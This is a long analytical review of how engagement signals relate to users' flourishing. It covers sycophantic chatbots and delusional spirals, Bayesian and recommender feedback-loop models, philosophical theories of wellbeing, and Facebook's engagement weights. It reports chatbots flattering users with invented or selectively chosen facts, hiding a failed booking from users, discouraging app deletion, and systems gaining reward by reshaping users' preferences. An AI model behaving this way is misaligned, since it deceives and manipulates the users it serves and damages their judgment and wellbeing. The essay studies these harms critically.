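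This changes the result of the loop example, in which the chatbot reacts only to the user's last message. Suppose it also carries over a tenth of its own previous intensity. In the calmer version, where the product is 0.945, intensity would then grow by 4.5 per cent each round, and after 50 rounds it would be nine times its starting level instead of close to zero. A user who calms down a little may therefore not calm the conversation. Starting a new conversation might work better if the chatbot doesn't remember the old one.

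Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model without the path from chatbot to user, and it matched the data significantly worse. With 180,921 user messages, though, even a small influence would be statistically significant. Including the path raises the probability that the model assigns to the label each message received by only about 0.8 per cent on average.

Better prediction also doesn't prove causation. The automatic labels missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters judged delusional. When a chatbot echoes a belief that the labels missed, its reply is evidence of what the user already thought, so it can help predict the user's next message without having influenced it. The researchers acknowledge that their model treats the labels as free of error. The results are consistent with a two-way loop, but they don't establish one or show whether it was past the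 tipping point.

A chatbot might fail to break off a conversation partly because its training seldom rewards it for doing so. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when the reward covers a single turn, the system gets no clear signal to stop and bring an escalating user back to reality. They base this on reported cases and have no new data. Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, did learn to say goodbye, but it did so whether or not the user needed a break.

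### Could it happen to a perfect reasoner?

People often assume that only someone gullible or already ill could be talked into a delusion. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model in which the user reasons perfectly from the evidence she receives. The user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. It is, but she starts out undecided, at 50 per cent. Each round has four steps:

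1. She states an opinion. If she is 70 per cent sure that the claim is true, she says so with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise says the opposite.
2. The chatbot finds two new facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
3. With probability $\pi$ the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
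4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of $\pi$, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot. It became more common as $\pi$ rose, and the increase was already significant at $\pi = 0.1$. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users ended up deluded, and which ones did depended on the opinion they happened to voice first.

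The model's settings show why. Each reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so she needs 12 more replies for the falsehood than for the truth to reach 99 per cent. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of ever getting there is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8 per cent. With a sycophantic one, the chance that a reply supports the truth depends on $p$, her current belief in it:

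$$0.6(1-\pi) + \pi p$$

At $\pi = 0.5$ this drops below one half when $p$ is under 40 per cent. Below that level, the replies move her further from the truth on average, and the effect grows the further she moves. A few unlucky facts at the start can be enough to bring $p$ under 40 per cent. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models were sycophantic 50 to 70 per cent of the time, but treat it as a rough guide.

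To check that the loop caused the delusions, they also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also deluded some users, but significantly fewer at every value of $\pi$ above zero.

Two remedies helped but did not solve the problem. The first was to stop the chatbot from lying while still letting it choose which fact to mention. Even when the user is wrong, at least one of the two facts supports her 64 per cent of the time, so a sycophantic chatbot can usually flatter her with a true one. The second was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her judge how far to trust it. This greatly reduced delusions, but for values of $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5 they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the flattery was so constant that she noticed it and disregarded the chatbot. Combining the remedies kept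 the risk low, although it still rose with sycophancy. For warned users, the truthful chatbot was more dangerous than the one that could lie, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

How far this applies to real people depends on the assumptions, and several of them matter a lot.

The warned user is the fairer test of whether good reasoning protects people, because the unwarned user reasons ideally but starts with a false belief about her source. The added risk for the warned user was small.

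The 50 per cent starting point suits an open question better than a bizarre one. Someone who gives a strange idea a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true would need 29 surplus replies instead of 12. She would also hardly ever voice the idea, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly confirm her sensible view. The researchers found that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowered the rates but did not change the pattern. The model therefore explains how someone becomes certain of a doubtful business plan more convincingly than how someone comes to believe he lives in a false universe.

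She also hears from nobody but the chatbot. Outside facts would help, but when $\pi$ is 0.5 and she is nearly convinced of the falsehood, it would take two independent facts of the same quality to offset each reply on average. Friends would struggle to supply that many if she is exchanging hundreds of messages a day, though one trusted friend may influence her much more than one fact does in the model.

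Finally, the model covers belief but leaves out excitement, sleep and affection. It does show that a harmful loop can form without illness or poor reasoning.

### From one conversation to the next

Most people calm down between conversations, so whether intensity builds up over weeks depends on how much carries over. If each conversation triples a user's intensity and 40 per cent of it remains when the next begins, intensity rises by a fifth each time. If only 30 per cent remains, it falls by a tenth.

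In chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues, some users invented rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions and to check that it was still the same one. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would maintain its personality, pasted the result into several conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot eventually told him he had "built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A memory feature provides some of this continuity automatically, and OpenAI found that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse. Nobody seems to have measured whether an intense conversation makes the next one start more intensely, so that link is an inference.

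Theory on this slower loop comes mainly from recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or posts to show people. In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a user's interest in an item, $\mu$, changes each time the system shows it. In the simplest version,

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\,\mu_t + b$$

With $k = 0.08$ and $b = 0$, this is the same as the loop example, which grows by 8 per cent a step. The researchers call interest "degenerate" if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started, towards either obsession or disgust. They proved that this happens under fairly mild conditions. The main condition is that strong interest tends to grow, and strong dislike tends to deepen, each time the item appears.

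Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user whose interest rose slightly with every click and fell slightly with every item ignored. Four of the five recommendation methods they tried quickly narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. The fifth chose items at random, and interest still became extreme eventually, but more slowly. In this theory, the instability comes from the user, and the system only speeds it up or slows it down. They propose steadily adding new items and limiting how often anyone sees the same one, whereas a chatbot that returns to the woman's business plan every evening keeps repeating the same topic.

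The researchers assumed that interest reinforces itself in this way, and they admit that the real dynamics are usually unknown. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) also objects that their model treats items as independent, whereas real systems infer a person's taste for one item from reactions to others. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied a type of system that makes such inferences, and Facebook (2021) cautiously summarised their conclusion as amplification "for certain user behaviors". Kalimeris and colleagues also tested ways of limiting the problem on a large video service. Showing people less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2 per cent, so weakening this loop need not reduce engagement.

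Records of behaviour can also exaggerate how much people change. In the simulations of *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), users' recorded profiles drifted away from their original tastes even though the tastes themselves had not changed, because people can click only on what they are shown. Similarly, if a chatbot brings up the business plan every evening, its log will fill with talk about business whether or not the woman has come to care more about it. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West point out in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated programs that blindly follow recommendations end up at extreme content, but real users mostly reach such content by other routes.

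### From one model version to the next

The slowest loop is the company's retraining of the model, in which each version helps produce the conversations used to train the next. Nie and colleagues collected fresh conversations for every update, and an A/B test supported this practice. A model trained on conversations from the most recent version beat one trained on older conversations by 10.6 per cent in depth of engagement and 1.6 per cent in breadth.

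That material changes fast. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from that batch 61 per cent of the time. On the next three batches, collected by the end of December, it did no better than chance. Changes in the chatbots, topics and users could all have contributed to the drop. The loop doesn't necessarily escalate, because people intervene, as the team did when emoji use surged.

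Enthusiasm and intensity could reinforce each other if each new version also changes who the users are, even if no one changes their mind. As an invented example, suppose half of the users enjoy intensity and half don't, and each new version keeps 80 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. After five versions, with no newcomers, the first group makes up 81 per cent of those who remain, and a company that trains on their reactions will find that most users like intensity. Nie and colleagues did not report who stayed and who left, so their work does not show whether this happens.

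A system could also raise its reward by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined this possibility. Ordinary training assumes that a person's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues let them change, and write $\theta_t$ for the person's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and mood. If the system counts each reaction as it comes in, as engagement-based recommenders do, it maximises

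$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $a_t$ is the system's action and $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the situations before and after it. The person doing the judging may differ from one step to the next, and the system's own actions can affect who that is.

In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, and each one after that gives +100. The total over $n$ steps is $100(n-2)$, so if leaving Bob alone gives zero reward, converting him gives a higher total from the third step on. After ten steps the total is 800. Under Bob's original preferences, the same ten steps would total −1,000.

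Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the first step is a loss. But it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting where a person can change only once, a system that plans far enough ahead always does better by influencing the person if the changed person gives a higher average reward. Most chatbot training described so far scores one reply at a time, so the horizon is very short. A company that keeps whichever version brings more people back after a week lengthens the horizon, even though no single model is planning anything.

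Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which version of a person's preferences should count, and found that each either risked harmful influence or was so cautious that the system could do very little. If only Bob's first preferences count, for example, the system will work to keep him as he was, even if he later changes his mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues don't want to rule out all influence, since people go to a tutor or a therapist to change. Their results concern what a reward encourages and don't show that any chatbot on the market has altered its users' preferences to make them easier to please.

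### Did the illness come first?

The main rival explanation for the delusional spirals is that people who are already becoming unwell seek out intense conversations. A person in the early stages of mania sleeps little, talks a lot and has grand ideas, and would send a chatbot the kind of messages these studies found. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, the chatbot provides the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway.

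The chat-log studies can't rule this out. Their participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers had no diagnoses. Individual histories don't settle it either. Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case Chandra and colleagues describe, had no history of mental illness and came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. But he was taking ketamine, which can itself distort a person's sense of reality, and he increased the dose on the chatbot's advice.

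There is some evidence that chatbots influence users as well as reflect their views. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, people randomly assigned to an approving chatbot ended up surer that they were in the right than those assigned to a disapproving one. This was a small shift in ordinary people's opinions after a short exchange, far from a delusion, but it shows that a chatbot can affect what a user believes. In the logs, the chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than the users did, which is hard to explain if they were only reflecting users' views.

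The two explanations are compatible, and a combination seems most likely. Mehta and colleagues note that mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and that whether they become a clinical problem depends mainly on how much they preoccupy and distress a person and how firmly the person believes them. Someone could start to become ill for unrelated reasons, turn to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake, and then get worse because of its replies.

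An experiment would settle how much the AI's replies contribute to delusions, but no ethics board would let researchers try to induce them. Companies' A/B tests come close, because they assign users to versions at random. If delusional messages increased more among users of a warmer or more agreeable version, prior illness could not explain the difference. Such messages are rare and automatic labels are often wrong, so the groups would have to be very large.

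## What flourishing is and why no signal is the same thing

Almost everyone agrees that a delusion is bad for the person who has it. Other effects of chatbots are harder to judge. The woman with the business plan had a thrilling night, and a lonely man may adore a chatbot that keeps him company. Whether either of them is worse off depends on what makes a life go well, and philosophers still disagree about that.

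### Three theories of a good life

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the main answers to that question into three groups. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them.

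Under hedonism, a thumbs-up is fairly direct evidence of flourishing, because people often click when they feel good. But a hedonist has to count the whole balance of pleasure and pain. The early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. A click comes from a single moment, so it doesn't show how long the pleasure lasts or what follows it. If the woman enjoys three hours of praise and then spends two days exhausted and embarrassed, her click would be the same, but the evening may have been a loss even by a hedonist's standard.

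Some hedonists define pleasure more broadly. Parfit describes a version in which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. His example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On this view, a thumbs-up for painful criticism may reflect a benefit that a measure of mood would miss.

Desire theories are the most favourable to user signals. They became dominant partly because economists could infer preferences from people's choices, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. A return visit looks like such a choice. But it is hard to decide which desires count. An angry teenager may briefly want to harm himself to spite his mother, and he would plainly be better off not getting what he wants.

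Adding up desires over a whole life doesn't solve the problem. Parfit imagines injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure, supplies are unlimited, and you suffer only if you go without for more than an hour. You would rather not be addicted, but this wish is weaker than your desire for each dose. With invented numbers, a fulfilled morning desire of strength 10 and a frustrated wish of strength 3 give a net gain of 7 each day. Parfit finds it implausible that this would make your life better, though a company that counted daily visits would consider you an ideal customer.

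His solution is to count only global desires, meaning desires about all or a large part of one's life. You would prefer a life without the drug, so the addiction makes your life worse. But global desires can rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could become a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives would be like. Some desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if fully informed. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all the facts and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, while others take the case as a reason to reject the theory.

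If informed, global desires are what matter, a thumbs-up shows only that the user thinks she has got something she currently wants. The woman wanted a sound business, but the chatbot praised a plan nobody had checked, so her desire could be unfulfilled without her knowing it. Parfit describes a theory under which someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off when deceived, even if he never finds out.

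The evidence is even weaker under objective list theories. Parfit lists being manipulated and being deceived among the things that might be bad for people, and a user may enjoy both. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, users gave good ratings to a chatbot that hid a failed booking by talking them out of the trip.

Philosophers usually place Aristotle's account of flourishing (*eudaimonia*) in this group. Aristotle argued that what is good for a being depends on its characteristic activity. For humans this is using reason, so a person flourishes by reasoning and acting well, in accordance with the virtues. He added that this takes a complete life, since one good day doesn't make a person happy. The argument has a well-known gap, because someone can be an admirable human being without their life going well for them.

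Critics also call objective lists elitist, since a life full of knowledge and achievement might not appeal to the person living it. Parfit ends with a possible compromise, in which people benefit from having things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. Knowledge or love without any pleasure would then have no value, and neither would pleasure in many other things. If this view is right, enthusiasm is necessary for a good life but can't make a life good on its own.

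### From a moment to a life

These theories disagree about a great deal, but one argument is meant to work under all of them:

1. People approve of a reply at a particular moment.
2. Flourishing concerns a whole life.
3. A chatbot can win approval at a moment by means that don't improve the person's life.
4. Approval is therefore at most evidence of flourishing.

Even if a good life is nothing more than many good moments, as a hedonist could argue, adding up clicks would count only the moments users spend in the app. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day is awake for about fifteen other hours. The company has no clicks from those hours, and no record of lost sleep, neglected friends or a better mood at work.

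Approval can also cover a longer period, as when someone writes after a year that a chatbot helped them leave a bad marriage. This is better evidence, but it still doesn't compare their life with the one they would otherwise have had. In Parfit's example, he stays at home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it, but he would never have regretted going to a party either. If a lack of regret proved that he had made the better choice, each evening would have been better than the other, which is impossible. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. The woman might resign and remain mildly glad that she did, even though she would have been much gladder if she had waited a year. Her reactions can't show this, because she only experiences the life in which she resigned.

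How much the shape of a whole life matters depends partly on the theory of flourishing. In *The Examined Life* (1989), excerpted in *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick compares a life in which happiness steadily increases with one in which it steadily declines, where the total is the same. He thinks most people would prefer the first and would even give up some happiness to have it. A strict hedonist denies that the order matters but still has to count later happiness. So under every theory, a reply's effects next month bear on whether it was good for the user. A reply that supplies a spreadsheet formula may have few later effects, and then a click is nearly enough evidence that the reply was good.

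There is already good evidence that approval can rise without any improvement in a person's life. Meta's chatbot earned heart reactions by saying goodbye, and people in a quarrel gave better ratings to a chatbot that took their side. In medicine, *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) distinguishes the "chat problem", which engineers solve by training a model to imitate human answers and please raters, from the patient's "treatment problem", which is to choose the treatment with the best expected outcome. For example, whether a patient should take a statin to lower cholesterol depends on how it would change their risk of a stroke or heart attack, on its side effects, and on how much each of these matters to them. The patient can like a clear, kind answer today, but the effect of following it may take years to appear.

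Desire theorists can reply that what people choose is part of their good as well as evidence of it. If a man wants to spend his evening joking with a chatbot, and does, then getting what he wanted is itself a benefit, even if nothing else comes of it. This seems right for matters of taste. Someone who likes cheerful replies is slightly better off getting them, and clicks are an excellent guide to that.

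But the reply doesn't show that approval is the same as flourishing. A click shows that the user believes a desire has been fulfilled, and that belief can be false. Even when the belief is true, the fulfilled desire is only part of the person's good, and a company that optimises hard for one part can damage the others, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies. The argument should instead conclude that approval is evidence of flourishing, and that what people approve of is sometimes a small part of it.

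### Wanting, liking and losing track of time

Return visits raise a separate problem, because people can want something without liking it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward never ate or drank voluntarily. But the rats still showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards a reward, and not the pleasure of having it. They argue that in people vulnerable to addiction, repeated drug use strengthens this pull for months or years, whether or not the person still enjoys the drug.

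They also describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

If chatbots can have a similar effect, hearts are probably closer to liking and return visits closer to wanting. But it is very uncertain whether they can. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs, although they also discuss whether it applies to behavioural addictions. Even with heroin, only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try it become addicted. Most people who open a chatbot every morning probably do so because it is useful.

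A desire theorist can refuse to count urges like those of the cocaine users towards a person's good. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes "wanting", a craving set off by cues, from ordinary wanting, which has a goal that the person could state. Fulfilling ordinary wants is more plausibly part of a person's good, but a log of visits doesn't show which kind of wanting led to each visit.

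Absorption needs a similar distinction. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied people such as climbers, chess players and surgeons, and called it *flow* when someone is so involved in a demanding activity that they become less self-conscious and lose track of time. Flow tends to arise when the task is just within a person's abilities, the goals are clear and feedback is immediate. People usually value it afterwards, whereas a gambler who loses track of time at a slot machine may wish the next day that he had stopped.

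A long chatbot session could be like either of these, since both would produce many messages and a late finish. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out whether the user felt able to stop and was glad of the session the next day. Even flow can do harm if a person gives up everything else for it.

### When the product changes the preference

People also adjust their desires to what they can get, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The monk is a related case, except that he never learned what he was missing. Adapting can also be wise, as when someone who can no longer run after an injury comes to love painting.

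Suppose a man talks to a chatbot companion every evening for a year, and then finds he prefers it to his friends, who interrupt, disagree and sometimes cancel. He may have learned something about what he enjoys, or he may have lost the habit of putting up with people. His heart reactions and return visits would look the same in both cases.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, treat this problem as central to aligning AI with human goals. Like Carroll and colleagues, they reject the assumption that preferences stay fixed. They add that a long relationship with a chatbot can also change how the user judges the chatbot's performance. *Socioaffective alignment* means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other.

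When this goes wrong, the result may be what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. Here, the AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Their examples include flattery and Replika companion chatbots that discouraged users from deleting the app. This can happen without anyone intending it, which Kirk and colleagues think may be the most worrying case.

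One account of wellbeing is based on three psychological needs, which are competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Each need leads to a conflict between one person's own interests. A chatbot that does a task immediately gives the user what they want now, but may stop them from learning to do it themselves. A trusted assistant can help someone choose when there is too much information, but people take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so the choice may not really be their own. A companion chatbot can relieve loneliness but leave its user less able to handle the conflicts and compromises of human relationships.

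Kirk and colleagues don't resolve these conflicts, and they acknowledge that legitimate changes of preference are hard to separate from undue influence. They want AI systems to help users notice patterns in the relationship that they would not endorse on reflection. This could help the man who now prefers his chatbot, if he would be dismayed to learn that its makers had rewarded it for keeping him online. It would help the monk less, because he might approve of his upbringing only because he knows no other. He would need to try gardening to have something to compare it with.

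### Four hard cases

In 1974 Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give you any experience you wanted. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank. Someone on the machine would presumably always give it a thumbs-up, but Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them.

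Most people do refuse, but their reasons are less clear than Nozick assumed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of participants in one survey by the philosopher Dan Weijers declined. About a third of them ignored the terms of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. People may also prefer whatever life they already have. When Weijers asked whether a stranger who had already spent half his life on a machine should choose it, 55 per cent said yes. Both surveys were small. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that 79 people answered the original question and 82 answered the one about the stranger. In another study, 53 per cent favoured a pill that gave pleasure without replacing the real world, compared with 29 per cent for the machine.

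The machine is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once thought. Nozick also had no objection to using it for a while. He gives a more modest example that is closer to chatbots, in which people take pride in their art while their friends and the critics only pretend to admire it. He doubts that anyone would want such a life for their children. A chatbot that praises every poem puts its user in a mild version of this position.

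Mania is a harder case for anyone who trusts approval. During a manic episode, a person may feel superb for a week or more, sleep very little and be certain of success. A hedonist has to count the feeling as a real good, and can call the episode bad only because of what often follows, such as debt or depression. A desire theorist can say that the person, when well, wants not to live like this, although some people miss the highs. Nozick's view allows a more direct answer, because he holds that we want our important emotions to fit the facts and want a life that happiness is a fitting response to. The elation of mania would be much the same whether the person's plan was good or hopeless. A manic user could also give a chatbot some of its warmest reactions when the user's judgment was least reliable.

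A novelist absorbed in writing a book for months can look similar from the outside, because she stays up late, misses meals and doesn't reply to friends. Yet she may count these months among the best of her life, and she could be right on all three theories. Anderson and colleagues make a related point that the pain of women in labour and athletes in the gym can be part of something good for them. Intensity is no more reliable as a sign of harm than approval is as a sign of benefit, and a chatbot that broke up every intense session would not serve the novelist well. But if she were neglecting her children, or if a chatbot's praise had hidden from her that the book was failing, we might judge those months differently even though she was just as absorbed.

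The theories disagree most about the lonely man who is happier with a chatbot companion. A hedonist would say he is better off for as long as the happiness lasts. A desire theorist would say it depends on what he wants. The chatbot may be enough if he wants someone to talk to at night, but probably not if he wants someone to love him back. Many objective-list theories include mutual love, which a chatbot presumably can't provide. The fair comparison, though, is with the life he would otherwise have, in which he might spend his evenings alone rather than with friends. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness often precedes stronger attachment to AI, so he could come to rely more on the chatbot and less on people. Two men could give the same number of hearts while one gains the confidence to call his sister and the other stops answering his sister's calls.

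### Measuring flourishing

Researchers assess how a life is going in several ways. On life-satisfaction scales, people rate their life as a whole. On Cantril's ladder, for example, they choose a rung between the worst possible life at the bottom and the best at the top. In *experience sampling*, which Csikszentmihalyi helped to develop, a device prompts people at random times of day to report what they are doing and how they feel. The novelist might report a miserable week in experience sampling and still put her life near the top of the ladder.

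The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele defines flourishing more broadly, as the degree to which every part of someone's life is going well, including their surroundings. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* lists his five main domains: happiness (including life satisfaction), physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. He adds financial and material security as a sixth because it helps people keep flourishing.

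His questionnaire has two questions for each domain, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. One question is whether people understand their purpose in life. *Higher exposure to childhood adversity associates with lower adult flourishing* explains that the average for the first five domains is the Flourish Index, and the average for all six is the Secure Flourish Index.

This measures flourishing much more closely than a heart reaction does, but people are still rating themselves. In *Thriving from work questionnaire*, the twelve questions had a reliability of 0.79, where a figure near 1 means that people's answers to the questions are closely correlated. That suggests the questions have something in common, but a good mood that raised every answer would produce the same result. Someone in a manic episode might well give themselves a ten for health, purpose and character. An average can also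 hide a loss. If a chatbot raised a user's score for happiness by three points and lowered their score for relationships by two, the Flourish Index would rise by 0.2.

If a company optimised such a score, the score would become another proxy that could rise without users flourishing. A chatbot could move users up Cantril's ladder by persuading them that the best possible life is not much better than the one they have, or by encouraging them to rate themselves generously. The company's average would rise if its unhappiest users left. Optimisation could also harm any part of flourishing that the score left out, and researchers disagree about what a questionnaire should include. *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, a review of the leading frameworks, found that they share a core of positive emotion, meaningful engagement and good relationships but differ on virtue and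 physical health.

Such measures are still worth having. If users' relationship scores fall after months of heavy use, the company learns something it couldn't learn from thumbs-up clicks. The scores are most informative if nobody has trained the chatbot to raise them.

### The charge of paternalism

If approval isn't the same as flourishing, someone, possibly an AI company, has to decide what flourishing is. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with them, partly because they know their circumstances better than anyone else and care more about the outcome. A company has only the transcript, and even the researchers who graded Claude's conversations for disempowerment potential could rarely tell what a user really valued. Some good businesses presumably began with a person too excited to sleep, and a chatbot trained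 to calm such people down might talk them out of starting.

The scale of these products adds to the worry, because a chatbot could impose one view of the good life on hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would never notice. *The Fertility of a Concept*, a review of research on flourishing, reports similar criticism of an "industry of happiness" that imposes ideas of wellbeing to control people's lives. The notion of adaptive preferences can also leave users no way to object. If a woman says she is happy with her chatbot companion, the company can reply that her preferences have adapted, and treat anything she says in her defence as further proof. And if running one's own life is part of flourishing, as many philosophers believe, then overriding people's choices for their own good damages part of the flourishing it is meant to protect.

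One reply is that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that someone can have a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. They could think that counting grass is a waste of a life, for example, and still insist that nobody may stop the grass-counter. This answers the philosophical charge but not the practical one, because a chatbot has to reply somehow and its makers have to decide how to train it. Training on clicks isn't neutral either, because the company chooses which clicks to use and how much weight to give them. Research on social media feeds has also found that what people click on can differ from what they say they want.

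A better reply is that honesty isn't paternalism. If a chatbot tells the woman that her financial forecast leaves out tax, she learns something and can still resign. It would be paternalistic to refuse to write her resignation letter or to quietly steer her away from the subject. Reducing sycophancy mostly requires honesty, which respects her judgment more than flattery does.

A chatbot should have the user's consent before doing more than that. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support flourishing, but they warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. They contrast consented guidance, where users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets the goals. People who want a system that just follows instructions should be able to choose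 one. Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode that users can overrule and that briefly explains its reasons when it disagrees. They concede that this wouldn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people.

Consent doesn't settle everything, because people change their minds. Suppose that over lunch the woman asks the chatbot to slow her down if she tries to make a big decision after midnight. At one in the morning she tells it to forget that and write her resignation letter. She was calmer at lunch, but calm people can be too timid, and none of the theories automatically gives priority to her earlier request. In her case, waiting until breakfast seems a fair compromise, because the letter can wait eight hours and she would still be free to send it.

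## Social media feeds ranked by engagement and their effect on users

People often use social media feeds in ways they didn't intend, such as staying for an hour when they meant to look for five minutes. The woman who asked her chatbot at lunch to slow her down, then told it at one in the morning to forget that, had a similar conflict. Social media companies were ranking posts by user signals long before anyone trained chatbots on such signals, so researchers have had time to run large experiments in which people left a platform or saw its posts in a different order.

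### How platforms rank posts

On Twitter, now called X, about 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day but read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The platform removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user, ranks them and inserts advertisements. To rank the candidates, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking a post or replying to it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen for that action, then adds up the results:

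$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action } k \mid \text{user, post})$$

The weights matter a great deal. The example below uses three weights that Facebook adopted in 2018: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. The probabilities and survey answers are invented.

| Post | Like | Emoji reaction | Comment | Score | Users who say they want more posts like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
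| A friend's holiday photos | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.70 | 70% |
| An explanation of a new local tax | 8% | 2% | 1% | 0.48 | 60% |
| A furious post about the other party | 5% | 10% | 4% | 1.75 | 25% |

The furious post ranks first by a wide margin, although users say they want it least. More than two thirds of its score comes from the 4 per cent of people who would stop to argue. If every action had a weight of 1, the photos would rank first with a score of 0.25, and the furious post would score 0.19.

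### Facebook's change of weights

Facebook adopted these weights because its users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, a decline that Metz reported from internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. That December the company planned a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for what people did with a post. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the points, which also included 5 for a reshare without text and 30 for a reshare with text. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected. In the example, a multiplier of just over 2.5 for friends would have put the holiday photos back on top.

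*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, in The Washington Post, reports that Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction as five likes from 2017. A Facebook employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to the part of the article reprinted by Machine Learning Times. Another internal report that year found that the new ranking had promoted articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

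Facebook gave all five emoji reactions the same weight, so an angry face counted as much as a heart. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post for a headline that suggested Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. In a report carried by Canal Meio, the Facebook spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions and done significant research before the launch, and that the goal was to improve people's experience. That may well be true. Comments between friends are a reasonable sign that a post mattered to them, but people also comment when they are annoyed.

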